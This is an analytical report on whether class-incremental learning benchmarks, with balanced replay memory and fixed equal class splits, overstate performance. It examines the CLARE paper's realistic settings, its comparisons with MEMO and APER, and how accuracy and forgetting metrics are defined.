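# Do class-incremental learning benchmarks with balanced memory and known class splits overstate model performance?

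## What does a class-incremental benchmark hold fixed?

Continual learning studies models whose training data arrives in sequence and changes in kind over time. In ordinary training, a model has all of its data from the start and can go through it in any order. A neural network trained on one batch of material after another tends to lose what it learned from earlier batches, because fitting the new data changes the weights that the old answers depended on. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in the late 1980s, and reducing it is still the field's main aim.

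Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, sort continual learning problems by what the model must work out at test time. In task-incremental learning, the model is always told which task an example comes from, so it only has to choose among that task's answers. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same but the inputs change, as when a system trained to recognize objects indoors must later recognize them outdoors. In class-incremental learning, the model must choose among all the classes it has met so far without being told the task. If it learned cats and dogs first and cows and horses later, it must also tell a cat from a cow, although it never trained on the two together.

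A class-incremental benchmark turns this last problem into a repeatable test, usually by dividing an existing set of labelled images into tasks. In most benchmarks, every task has the same number of classes, every class has the same number of images, and no class appears in more than one task. Whether these choices make the tested methods look better than they are depends on what each choice does, which is easiest to see in a single test.

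### One standard test

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images per class. The usual way of splitting it into tasks comes from *iCaRL*, in which Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues found no agreed protocol for class-incremental learning and proposed one. They put the classes in a fixed random order, trained on 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 at a time, and after each group tested the classifier on every class it had seen. *End-to-End Incremental Learning* (Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues, 2018) followed the same protocol. With five classes at a time, it gives 20 tasks of 2,500 training images each.

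Both groups also let their methods keep a replay memory, a small store of past images that the method mixes into later training. On CIFAR-100 it holds 2,000 images, 4% of the training set. The memory is balanced, meaning that every class seen so far gets the same quota:

$$n = \lfloor K/c \rfloor$$

Here $K$ is the size of the memory, $c$ is the number of classes seen, and the brackets mean rounding down. After the first task, the method can keep 400 of the 500 images of each class. After the second, ten classes share the memory and the quota falls to 200, so the method discards half of the images it had kept. The quota is 40 after ten tasks and 20 after the last. Rebuffi and colleagues store each class as a ranked list, with the most representative images first, and remove images from the end of the list as the quota shrinks.

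| Tasks completed | Classes seen | Stored images per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 400 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 |

Even this controlled test is quite imbalanced, because it balances the old classes only with each other. During the last task, the network trains on 500 images of each new class and 21 of each old one, a ratio of about 24 to 1.

The simplest score is last-task accuracy, the share of test images from all classes that the model labels correctly after training on the final task. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) uses this as one of its two main measures. The other is the average accuracy over the tasks, which gives weight to the early stages, when there are few classes to confuse.

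Such scores are easier to interpret alongside a high reference point, joint training, and a low one, naive fine-tuning. Joint training gives the network all the data at once, and it reached 68.6% in the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues. Naive fine-tuning trains on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. Rebuffi and colleagues' fine-tuned network, trained on ten classes at a time, ended up predicting only classes from the last batch. A network that does this cannot score above 10% when each batch holds a tenth of the classes, or above 5% in the 20-task version. Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Class-incremental learning* that accuracy under fine-tuning fell from 80.7% after the first of ten tasks, each with ten classes, to 7.9% after the last. Adding a memory of 2,000 images alone raised the final accuracy to 37.9%.

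### Five assumptions that usually come together

Kanagarajah, Ambegoda and Rodrigo (2023), in *SATHUR*, list three rules that define the usual set-up: tasks have the same number of classes, no class appears in two tasks, and the training images are balanced across classes. The standard test also assumes a balanced memory and a class split that researchers know before they tune their methods. An experimenter can drop any one of these five assumptions and keep the rest, and the assumptions do not all favour the same methods.

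In a class-incremental benchmark, classes do not recur in later tasks. Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021), in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, call this the "no repetition" constraint and write it as $C_i \cap C_j = \emptyset$ for any two different tasks $i$ and $j$, where $C_i$ is the set of classes in task $i$. They argue that it makes forgetting artificially severe, since in many real settings old material reappears naturally and refreshes what the model knows. On this argument, the constraint favours replay, because only a method with a memory sees old classes again. Its lead should shrink when the stream itself repeats them.

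Some methods without a memory also rely on the constraint. Masana and colleagues describe a variant of fine-tuning that freezes the output weights of old classes, on the assumption that a training session contains only new ones. It finished at 10.1%, compared with 7.9% for plain fine-tuning. If old classes did return, the frozen weights could not learn from them. iCaRL relies on the constraint less obviously. It selects images for its memory once per class, when the class first appears, which is a reasonable way to save computation if the class never returns.

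An equal number of classes per task matters most to methods that correct for task-recency bias, the tendency of a network to favour the classes it learned most recently. One such method, Bias Correction (BiC), adjusts the network's raw scores after training. Masana and colleagues explain that it learns a scaling factor and a shift for each task and applies them to every class in that task. This suits tasks of similar size. BiC and several other methods do not straightforwardly work when a task has only one class, because they train part of the system to tell the current task's classes apart. Masana and colleagues therefore left single-class tasks out of their comparison.

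Equal numbers of images per class could help the same family of methods. If one class in a task has 900 images and another has 100, the network will probably predict the larger class too often, and a correction that treats the whole task alike cannot undo that. Castro and colleagues instead train a second time on a subset with the same number of images from every class, so the rarest class limits how many images each class can contribute. That limit is the memory quota set by the researcher when the data are balanced, but it may be only a few images when they are not.

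Balanced memory means that a method reserves the same number of places for stored images of each class, however uneven the data stream is. Reservoir sampling instead gives every image the same chance of a place, so the memory reproduces any imbalance in the stream. The equal quota has no effect on methods that store no images. It should matter most to classifiers like iCaRL, which represents each class by the average of its stored images and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. That average is less reliable with 20 images than with 400, and less reliable still with two.

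The remaining assumption is that researchers can use the whole sequence of tasks to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the strength of the penalty on changing old weights. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) reports that many studies run through the whole sequence repeatedly and keep the settings that score best on held-out validation images. In a real deployment, the later tasks do not exist yet. Masana and colleagues object for the same reason, and add that the practice fits the settings to the end of one particular sequence. iCaRL's algorithm needs no advance information about which classes will come or how many, but tuning on the full sequence lets that information influence the settings. This could most help methods with many settings to adjust.

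### The generalized version

*Generalized Class Incremental Learning* (Mi, Kong and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework that drops the three assumptions about the data. *GACL* (2024) restates the framework's defining properties: the number of classes differs from task to task, classes from earlier tasks may reappear, and the classes within a task have different numbers of training images.

The framework builds each task by three random draws, which Kanagarajah and colleagues set out as follows. The first draw decides how many classes task $t$ will contain:

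$$K_t \sim \mathcal{D}(t)$$

The second decides which classes they are. Every class has a weight, collected in $W_t^1$, and classes with larger weights are more likely to appear:

$$S_t \sim \mathcal{R}(W_t^1, K_t)$$

The third decides how many images each chosen class contributes, using a second set of weights:

$$C_t \sim \mathcal{M}(W_t^2, S_t)$$

The familiar 20-task test on CIFAR-100 is a special case of the framework in which the first draw always returns five, a class's weight drops to zero once it has appeared, and every chosen class gets the same number of images. Each setting corresponds to one assumption, so changing them one at a time can in principle separate the assumptions' effects. However, the framework varies only the data. A model can still learn from a generalized stream with a perfectly balanced memory and with settings that its designers tuned on that same stream.

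Later test settings specify the distributions in different ways. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that one of them, Si-Blurry, is an instance of the framework. In Si-Blurry, some classes appear in only one task and others in several, and the number of classes per task varies. *Realistic Continual Learning Approach using Pre-trained Models* (Nasri, Gutiérrez-Álvarez and colleagues, 2024) assigns classes and images to tasks at random in a setting called RealCL, and compares it with SemiRealCL, in which only the number of classes per task is random.

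### Ten classes in five tasks

To see each assumption separately, suppose there are ten classes, A to J, with 1,000 training images in total and a memory that holds 100 images. Each row after the first relaxes one assumption, except the memory row, which also keeps the uneven image counts from the row above.

| What changes | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Training images | Memory at the end |
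|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A B | C D | E F | G H | I J | 100 per class | 10 per class |
| Classes recur | A B C D | A E F G | B E H I | C F H J | D G I J | 50 per class at each of two appearances | 10 per class |
| Classes per task vary | A | B C D E | F | G H I | J | 100 per class | 10 per class |
| Images per class vary | A B | C D | E F | G H | I J | 180 of A, C, E, G and I; 20 of the others | 10 per class |
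| Memory follows the data | A B | C D | E F | G H | I J | 180 of A, C, E, G and I; 20 of the others | about 18 of each large class, 2 of each small one |
| Split unknown during tuning | A B | C D | E F | G H | I J | 100 per class | 10 per class |

When classes recur, each task still has 200 images and each class still has 100, as in the first row, but a model sees A again in task 2 even without any memory. The recurring version also has four classes per task instead of two. This difference is unavoidable because five tasks of two classes each only have room for the ten classes to appear once. Experiments on recurrence have the same problem, since bringing classes back also changes the size, number or content of the tasks.

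The memory row needs uneven data because the filling rule makes much difference only when both assumptions fail together. On the balanced stream of the first row, reservoir sampling would store ten images of each class on average, so an equal quota would do little more than remove random variation. With uneven data, a class may also have too few images to fill its quota. After task 1, the quota gives each of the two classes 50 places, but B has only 20 images.

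The last row has the same data as the first. The only difference is that the researcher must choose the settings using another dataset or the tasks that have already arrived. A generalized stream, as Mi and colleagues define it, would combine the three changes to the data. For example, task 1 might contain 90 images of A and 10 of B, and task 2 might contain another 30 of A, 60 of C, 5 of D and 80 of E.

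### Three ways to overstate

Nasri and colleagues ask how far leading methods have benefited from the idealized set-up. That benefit could take several forms. Suppose method X scores 60% on the standard test and method Y scores 50%. If relaxing an assumption lowers the scores to 45% and 35%, the benchmark inflated both scores but still identified the better method. If the new scores are 52% and 50%, the benchmark inflated the gap, and X may not be worth any extra resources it needs. If they are 45% and 48%, the benchmark ranked the methods in the wrong order.

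A benchmark can bias absolute scores and the gaps between methods in opposite directions. The argument of Cossu and colleagues implies that forbidding classes from recurring makes absolute scores too low and the lead of replay methods too large.

Even when all tasks have the same number of classes, that number can change both the gap between methods and their ranking. Castro and colleagues compared their method with iCaRL on CIFAR-100, using accuracy averaged over the tasks. With two classes per task, their method led by 63.8% to 54.1%. With 20, it led by only 63.7% to 62.0%, and with 50, iCaRL led by 61.8% to 60.8%. A third method, which keeps no images, rose from 9.6% with two classes per task to 52.9% with 50. The two-class results alone would therefore make the choice among these methods seem much more important than it is with 50 classes per task.

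Drops in absolute score also need to be compared with joint training on the same images, because taking images away from some classes makes them harder to learn under any kind of training. If a continual method lost ten points on uneven data and joint training lost eight, most of the drop would come from the data, and only the remaining two points would reflect a weakness in continual learning that did not show up on the balanced benchmark.

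## What happened when methods were tested on random class splits?

In 2024, Nasri and colleagues trained their own method, CLARE, on the same images with the standard split and with random splits. When they scattered the images across tasks at random, so that classes recurred, CLARE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by less than one point. When they kept each class within a single task but varied the number of classes per task, it fell by 4 to 8 points. They also report that a competing method, MEMO, scored more than 17 points lower with randomly scattered images than on the standard split, although the two MEMO figures come from different experiments.

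### Three ways to divide the data

Nasri and colleagues call the standard equal split the "unrealistic" setting. In the SemiRealCL setting, each class still appears in only one task, but the number of classes per task is random. In their example with ten classes and five tasks, the first task might have three classes, the second two and the third one. On CIFAR-100, all 500 training images of a class are in the same task, however many classes that task has.

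RealCL does not control how classes or images are distributed across tasks. A class may appear in any number of tasks, with any number of images in each.

The paper by Nasri and colleagues has two versions that define RealCL differently. The first required RealCL to be "memory-less", meaning that a system could use only the current task's data, which would have excluded CLARE because it stores images. A later, undated revision allows a small replay memory but not the complete datasets of earlier tasks. It also adds a fourth dataset, another competing method and a discussion of limitations.

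### How CLARE works

CLARE has three parts: a replay memory, an image encoder with frozen weights, and a small trainable network. The encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, and turns each image into a list of 512 numbers that describe its content. The trainable network has three layers and uses those numbers to score each class.

For each new task, CLARE goes through the same steps:

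1. It copies a random selection of the task's images into the memory.
2. If the memory is too full, it discards images at random.
3. It runs the stored images through the encoder.
4. It adds an output to the small network for each class that is new.
5. It trains the small network on the stored images.

CLARE trains only on the images in its memory, so it never uses images from the current task that it did not store. In its basic form, it also trains the small network from scratch after every task. The final classifier therefore depends only on which images are in the memory at the end. Two streams that leave similar memories should lead to similar accuracy, even if their tasks were very different.

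### CLARE's accuracy in the three settings

Nasri and colleagues tested CLARE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 each. The table gives last-task accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Dataset | Stored images | Equal split | SemiRealCL | RealCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
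| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.39 ± 0.05 | 89.38 ± 0.24 | 89.90 ± 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 63.95 ± 0.07 | 56.42 ± 3.24 | 63.11 ± 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 69.22 ± 0.06 | 63.11 ± 2.44 | 68.76 ± 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8,000 | 72.98 ± 0.15 | 68.76 ± 1.80 | 72.26 ± 0.27 |
| TinyImageNet | 2,000 | 56.40 ± 0.13 | 47.71 ± 3.40 | 54.95 ± 0.24 |
| TinyImageNet | 4,000 | 62.55 ± 0.08 | 56.26 ± 3.20 | 61.61 ± 0.09 |
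| TinyImageNet | 8,000 | 66.86 ± 0.07 | 61.94 ± 2.73 | 66.19 ± 0.29 |

RealCL, the setting that relaxes the most assumptions, reduced performance the least. CLARE scored 0.5 to 1.5 points lower in RealCL than on the equal split for the two larger datasets, and half a point higher for CIFAR-10. The first version of the paper nevertheless describes the equal split as CLARE's best setting regardless of the number of classes. In the revision, Nasri and colleagues limit that claim to CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

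SemiRealCL made no difference on CIFAR-10, but it lowered scores by 4.2 to 7.5 points on CIFAR-100 and by 4.9 to 8.7 on TinyImageNet. The drops were largest with the smallest memory. Results also varied much more between runs. With 2,000 stored images on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was 3.24 points, compared with 0.07 on the equal split, so a single SemiRealCL run could easily be three points above or below the average. Testing two methods on one random split each could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

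On both larger datasets, CLARE needed about twice as much memory in SemiRealCL to match its accuracy on the equal split. On TinyImageNet, for example, it reached 56.26% with 4,000 images in memory in SemiRealCL and 56.40% with 2,000 on the equal split. In the other three comparisons, the two accuracies were also within a point of each other.

On CIFAR-100, the SemiRealCL averages for 4,000 and 8,000 images, 63.11 and 68.76, are identical to the RealCL averages for 2,000 and 4,000. If SemiRealCL roughly halves the useful memory, these averages should be similar, but given how much the runs varied, the odds against two exact matches are tens of thousands to one, so someone may have copied a number into the wrong cell.

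If so, the error is probably small. Nasri and colleagues report average global forgetting, which is the accuracy after the first task minus the accuracy after the last, divided by the number of tasks. For SemiRealCL, combining this with the last-task figures gives a first-task accuracy of 97.2%, 97.3% and 97.4% for the three memory sizes. These values would not be so close if one of the last-task figures were badly wrong. The RealCL figures are also close to the average accuracies reported for the same runs.

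### Why unequal tasks hurt CLARE

Nasri and colleagues attribute the SemiRealCL losses to a severely imbalanced memory. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 500 images for every class, and SemiRealCL does not change that, so the imbalance cannot come from class size. Reservoir sampling would have stored about 20 images of each CIFAR-100 class in a memory of 2,000 images.

The likely cause is that CLARE fills its memory task by task. Suppose that each of 20 tasks ends up with 100 of the 2,000 places in memory, and that ten tasks have one class each while the other ten have nine. The ten classes that arrived alone then have 100 stored images each. The other 90 have about 11 each, a little over half of the 20 they would have on the equal split. Doubling the memory would give them about 22, which fits the pattern in the results. This example is only an illustration, because the published algorithm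 does not fix how many images each task contributes, but some rule of this kind must apply for equal-sized classes to end up with unequal shares.

If this explanation is right, most of the SemiRealCL loss comes from how CLARE fills its memory. A method with an equal quota per class would end with 20 images of each class however the classes were grouped. It would avoid this problem, though unequal tasks could still cause others.

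CIFAR-10 was unaffected, probably because its memory was large for so few classes. A memory of 1,000 images holds an average of 100 for each of the ten classes. Even a class with a third of that would have about 33 stored images, while the average CIFAR-100 class has 20 in a memory of 2,000.

### What random dealing does to the tasks

Nasri and colleagues describe RealCL's unpredictability as a greater challenge for continual learning, but whether RealCL is the hardest of the three settings depends on how the random draw works. They write that RealCL allocates training samples to tasks at random. If this means that each image is equally likely to go to any of the 20 tasks, the tasks will hardly differ from each other.

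Each of the 500 training images in a CIFAR-100 class misses a given task with probability 19/20, so the chance that all of them miss it is

$$\left(\frac{19}{20}\right)^{500} \approx 7 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about 7 in a trillion. There are 2,000 combinations of a class and a task, and even so the chance that any class is absent from any task is only about 1 in 70 million. A typical task would have about 25 images of every class, give or take 5. The first task would already contain all 100 classes, and each later task would be another small sample of the same data.

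Training on a stream like this is close to ordinary training on shuffled data, except that the images come in 20 portions. It removes the main difficulty of class-incremental learning, because the model trains on all the classes together from the start.

CLARE's memory would hardly change either. A random sample of 2,000 images from CIFAR-100 has an average of 20 images per class, with a standard deviation of about 4. Nasri and colleagues describe the memory on the equal split as balanced, or 20 images per class. A classifier trained on 24 images of one class and 16 of another should do almost as well as one trained on 20 of each, especially when CLIP can already largely tell the images apart.

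This reasoning also implies that the remaining loss from RealCL should be largest on TinyImageNet with the smallest memory, because random variation matters more when there are few images per class. The next table compares the variation expected from a purely random sample with CLARE's actual loss.

| Dataset and memory size | Stored images per class in a random sample | Variation relative to the average | Points lost in RealCL |
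|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, 2,000 | 10 ± 3.1 | 31% | 1.45 |
| TinyImageNet, 4,000 | 20 ± 4.4 | 22% | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 20 ± 4.4 | 22% | 0.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 8,000 | 40 ± 6.0 | 15% | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-100, 4,000 | 40 ± 6.0 | 15% | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100, 8,000 | 80 ± 8.2 | 10% | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 100 ± 9.4 | 9% | −0.51 |

The losses mostly shrink as the expected variation shrinks. CIFAR-100 with 8,000 images is an exception, and an uneven memory cannot explain why CIFAR-10 improved. However, these differences are about half a point and could easily come from the choice of which images to store.

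### Were the tasks really drawn this way?

The claim that the images were dealt out evenly is an inference. The formal definition of RealCL only makes the set of classes in each task random, which would also allow first drawing a few classes for a task and then drawing images from them. In one passage, Nasri and colleagues describe RealCL as introducing "tasks with randomly sampled classes", which sounds more like that procedure. In the revision, they also plot the number of samples per class over 20 tasks on CIFAR-100 to illustrate how variable and unpredictable RealCL is.

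The results are much more consistent with each class being spread evenly across the tasks. In RealCL, CLARE's average accuracy over all 20 tasks is almost the same as its accuracy after the last one. If the first tasks had contained only some of the classes, the early tests would have been easier, and the average would have been well above the final score, as it is in the other two settings.

Nasri and colleagues also ran an experiment with 50 tasks. The chance that a CIFAR-100 class misses a given task is still only about 4 in 100,000, so CLARE should perform about the same on RealCL as it did with 20 tasks. With 2,000 stored images, they report 63.08 ± 0.06% for 50 tasks, compared with 63.11 ± 0.50% for 20. The SemiRealCL result changed much more, rising from 56.42% to 61.23 ± 0.71%. Tasks averaged two classes instead of five, which left less scope for large differences in task size, so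 the memory was probably more even. The forgetting results fit less well, because the two measures of forgetting should agree when every task contains every class, but they differ by about a third of a point with 50 tasks.

The score of naive fine-tuning is the clearest sign that old classes are easy to remember in RealCL. It reached 44.63% there, while a network that predicts only the latest classes can score at most 5% on the standard 20-task test.

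Nasri and colleagues present RealCL as a generalization of all the usual settings. By definition it is one, because a random process could in principle produce any division of the images, including the equal split. But if images are assigned to tasks independently and with equal chances, the result will almost always be 20 tasks with nearly the same mix of classes as the full dataset. CLARE's steady accuracy in RealCL is therefore weak evidence that it could handle a stream in which classes disappear for long periods or arrive in very different amounts.

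### How other methods compared

Nasri and colleagues also compared CLARE with naive fine-tuning and two published methods, MEMO and APER, on CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks. MEMO stores old images and adds new layers during training, but shares the earlier layers between tasks to save space. APER adapts a pre-trained model during the first task, then represents each class by a prototype, a typical point among the features of the class's images. The paper's revision added the comparison with APER.

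| Method | Network | Equal split | RealCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| APER | Pre-trained model, adapted in the first task | 72.5 | 70.66 ± 0.51 |
| CLARE, continuing from earlier weights | Frozen CLIP encoder | – | 67.03 ± 0.22 |
| CLARE, basic form | Frozen CLIP encoder | 63.95 ± 0.07 | 63.39 ± 0.40 |
| MEMO | ResNet-32 | 62.59 | 45.06 ± 0.37 |
| Naive fine-tuning | ResNet-32 | – | 44.63 ± 0.73 |

The RealCL figure for basic CLARE is 63.39% here and 63.11% in the earlier table, which gives a rough idea of how much repeated experiments differ.

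From these results, Nasri and colleagues conclude that a leading score on a conventional benchmark does not necessarily carry over to more realistic conditions. Their main example is MEMO, which is 1.4 points behind CLARE on the equal split but 18 points behind in RealCL. Taken at face value, this would mean that the standard benchmark hid a large difference between the two methods. However, APER, CLARE and MEMO rank in the same order in both columns.

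The two MEMO scores are hard to compare, partly because Nasri and colleagues had to change the method. MEMO normally chooses the most representative images of a class from all of that class's images, but a task in RealCL may contain only a few of them. The adapted version picks representative images from the current task, then randomly selects which new and old images to keep in memory, with no fixed quota per class. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from the new stream or from the new selection rule. Testing the adapted version on the equal split would have helped to separate the two effects.

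The equal-split score of 62.59% also comes from MEMO's original paper, *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022), and the original experiments may have allowed much more storage. That paper compares methods at the same total storage, counting both the network and the stored images. The limit is set by the method that needs the most storage, which keeps several complete networks, and the other methods use the space they save to store more images. For CIFAR-100 with five classes per task, the limit is 41.22 megabytes, whereas 2,000 uncompressed CIFAR images take up about 6 megabytes. If the 62.59% comes from that comparison, MEMO probably had many more than 2,000 images to replay. In the first version of their paper, Nasri and colleagues gave 2,000 images as the memory size for the whole RealCL comparison, but the revision gives that size only for CLARE.

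The methods also use different networks, which complicates the comparison. CLARE and APER start with models that learned general visual features from large collections of other images, while MEMO uses ResNet-32, a small network that learns its features only from CIFAR-100. Nasri and colleagues acknowledge this in the revision and say that they are comparing complete systems. Such a comparison is reasonable for choosing a system, but it makes it difficult to tell which part of a system explains its performance on the random split.

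The naive fine-tuning result suggests that the network matters a great deal in RealCL. MEMO beat naive fine-tuning by only 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs, so MEMO's memory and extra layers gave it almost no advantage. This makes sense if every task contains every class. Replay then loses its advantage, as Cossu and colleagues' argument implies, and extra layers add little when no new classes arrive.

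So MEMO's low score probably doesn't come from forgetting whole classes. Both ResNet-32 methods were still improving as the tasks went by, but they finished far below the 68.6% that Rebuffi and colleagues obtained with joint training on CIFAR-100. They may have learned too little to build good visual features from portions of 2,500 images, with about 25 per class. On the equal split, the same network would have 500 images of each new class at once. CLARE avoids the problem because its visual features are in place before the first task.

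This partly supports Nasri and colleagues, who argue that methods like MEMO benefit from complete access to each class. Having all of a class's images together does seem to give methods a real advantage on the standard benchmark. But this advantage is different from those that balanced tasks and a balanced memory provide, and its size is uncertain because the two MEMO scores come from different experiments. The comparison also lacks joint-training results for each network, which would have shown how much of the gap is due to the network.

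APER's accuracy fell much less, from 72.5% to 70.66%. Its equal-split score has no reported spread, so it is unclear how much of the 1.8-point difference is random variation. In RealCL, its accuracy stayed almost level from the first task onwards. Nasri and colleagues link this to APER adapting its pre-trained model only once.

CLARE did gain from later tasks when it kept its old weights. The version that continued from the previous task's network reached 67.03%, compared with 63.39% for the version that retrained from scratch for each task. Its memory was the same size, but the images in it changed from task to task, so by the end it had trained on many more different images. If RealCL supplies fresh images of every class in every task, this version can benefit from them with little risk of forgetting.

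### The reversal on CUB-200

CUB-200 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and telling the species apart requires attention to fine detail. In RealCL with 20 tasks, APER scored 55.73% on CUB-200, while CLARE scored 61.41% in its basic form and 66.48% when it continued from earlier weights. On CIFAR-100, however, APER scored higher than both versions of CLARE.

Nasri and colleagues treat this as evidence that CLARE is strong in realistic conditions. But both rankings come from RealCL, so the difference between them is the dataset. The CUB-200 comparison includes no equal-split scores, and CLARE might also be ahead of APER on equal splits.

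The datasets differ in ways that could favour CLARE on CUB-200. A memory of 2,000 images is 4% of the CIFAR-100 training set but at least 17% of the CUB-200 training set, so CLARE could keep a much larger share of the images it had seen. CUB-200 also has only about 60 images per species, including test images. If 30 of those were used for training, random dealing would give each task an average of 1.5 images per species and, on average, no images of about 21% of species. APER would then have to adapt its model using very few examples of each bird, and none of some species. Random dealing produces nearly identical tasks only when classes are large, and of the four datasets in the study, CUB-200 is the one where RealCL comes closest to the irregular stream its name suggests.

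## What do last-task accuracy, average accuracy and forgetting each measure?

The three settings rank differently on each measure in CLARE's CIFAR-100 results. SemiRealCL is the worst setting by last-task accuracy but the best by average accuracy, and RealCL has by far the least forgetting. Nasri and colleagues took all of these scores from the same runs. The scores are shown here in percentage points for a memory of 2,000 images.

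| Score | Equal split | SemiRealCL | RealCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-task accuracy | 63.95 | 56.42 | 63.11 |
| Average accuracy | 77.81 | 79.61 | 63.19 |
| Average global forgetting | 1.79 | 2.04 | 0.00 |
| Average task forgetting | 1.70 | 2.28 | 0.00 |

The disagreement comes from how the scores are built, and only the first row allows a fair comparison of the settings.

### The accuracy matrix

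Most scores in continual learning come from one grid of numbers. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test a model on every task after each stage of training. They write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$'s test images after training on task $i$. Here is an invented example with four tasks of equal size:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | All classes seen |
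|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 70 | – | – | – | 70.0 |
| Task 2 | 80 | 75 | – | – | 77.5 |
| Task 3 | 60 | 65 | 80 | – | 68.3 |
| Task 4 | 50 | 55 | 65 | 85 | 63.8 |

The last column is the mean of each row:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} R_{t,j}$$

Last-task accuracy is the bottom entry in the column, $A_T$, which is 63.8%. Average accuracy is the mean of the whole column, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t A_t$, which is 69.9%. The names vary between papers, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "average accuracy" for what this report calls last-task accuracy.

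A plain mean of each row is right only when the tasks are the same size. If one task has a single class and another has nine, the single class counts as much as the nine together. *CI-CBM* (2026) therefore recommends weighting each task by its size when the tasks are unequal.

To measure what later training does to earlier tasks, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define backward transfer. It compares each task's final accuracy with its accuracy just after the model learned it:

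$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)$$

In the example it is −18.3 points. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, instead compare the final accuracy with the best the model ever reached on that task:

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T} R_{l,j}-R_{T,j}\right)$$

The task 1 column is their own example. Accuracy rose from 70% to 80% before falling to 50%, so the loss is 20 points under backward transfer (from 70%) and 30 under their measure (from 80%). Forgetting in the example averages 21.7 points over the first three tasks. *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) still reports this version of forgetting alongside average and final accuracy.

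Nasri and colleagues use two other definitions. Global forgetting is the drop in accuracy on all classes seen so far from one task to the next, $A_{k-1}-A_k$. Task forgetting is the drop on a fixed set of test images, $A_k - A'_k$, where $A'_k$ is the accuracy on the classes of the first $k$ tasks after the model has also learned task $k+1$. Averaged over the tasks, the two measures are 1.6 and 4.2 points in the example. The same results can therefore give forgetting of 1.6, 4.2, 18.3 or 21.7 points, depending on the definition.

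All four measures can also look good because a model learned little in the first place. A network frozen after task 1 learns nothing later that it could forget. Chaudhry and colleagues pair forgetting with a measure called intransigence, $I_k = a^*_k - R_{k,k}$, where $a^*_k$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference model trained on all the data so far. The frozen network would have no forgetting but very high intransigence.

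### What global forgetting adds up to

When global forgetting is averaged over $K$ tasks, every accuracy between the first and the last cancels out:

$$\frac{1}{K}\left[(A_1-A_2)+(A_2-A_3)+\dots+(A_{K-1}-A_K)\right]=\frac{A_1-A_K}{K}$$

A method that collapsed halfway through and recovered would get the same score as one that declined steadily.

On the equal split, the formula gives CLARE a first accuracy of $63.95 + 20 \times 1.79 = 99.75\%$. It gives 99.82% with 4,000 stored images and 99.78% with 8,000. Scores this high are plausible because the first test has only five classes, which CLIP's features separate easily. The last test has 100 classes, so average global forgetting on the equal split largely reflects the increase in the number of classes.

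Overwritten weights cannot explain CLARE's fall in accuracy, because its basic form retrains from scratch after every task. As tasks are added, CLARE has more classes to tell apart and its memory holds fewer images of each. Having fewer images per class explains only part of the fall. With four times as much memory, CLARE still lost 27 points between the first test and the last, compared with 36 with the original memory.

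Even joint training, in which a network learns from all the data at once, would show average global forgetting. Suppose one network scores 95% on the first five classes, and a jointly trained network scores the 68.6% that Rebuffi and colleagues reported for all 100. Average global forgetting over 20 tasks would then be 1.3 points.

In RealCL, where the first test is about as hard as the last, CLARE began and ended at about 63%, which gives a forgetting score of 0.00. With larger memories the score was negative, −0.17 for 4,000 images and −0.34 for 8,000, probably because the first task has about 2,500 images, too few to fill either memory. Both versions started at about 65.4% and improved as the memory filled up. If the 4,000-image version scored 65.36% once and 68.76% in the other 19 tests, its average accuracy would be 68.59%, close to the 68.53% that Nasri and colleagues report.

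They take CLARE's low forgetting in RealCL as a sign of its robustness, but acknowledge that drawing every task from one closed dataset makes the setting easier than a real stream. The other methods' scores suggest that the setting explains the low forgetting better than CLARE's robustness does. Average task forgetting in RealCL was −1.20 for naive fine-tuning and −1.35 for MEMO, compared with −0.17 for APER and −0.002 for basic CLARE. The two least accurate methods score best on this measure because they started low and had the most room to improve.

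Average global forgetting also depends on two other features of the benchmark, the difficulty of the first task and the number of tasks. *Rethinking Momentum Knowledge Distillation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) tests GSA, an online method, on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and gives a first-task accuracy of 51.6% for a hard group of classes and 72.1% for an easy one. If both runs ended at the same accuracy, the easy start would add two points to average global forgetting, more than CLARE's score on the equal split. CLARE's fall of 35.8 points would give a score of 0.72 if spread over 50 tasks instead of 20.

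Task forgetting avoids the cancellation but not the growth in difficulty. The two measures are related as follows, where $s$ is the new classes' share of the test images and $N_{k+1}$ is the accuracy on them:

$$A_k - A_{k+1} = (A_k - A'_k) + s\,(A'_k - N_{k+1})$$

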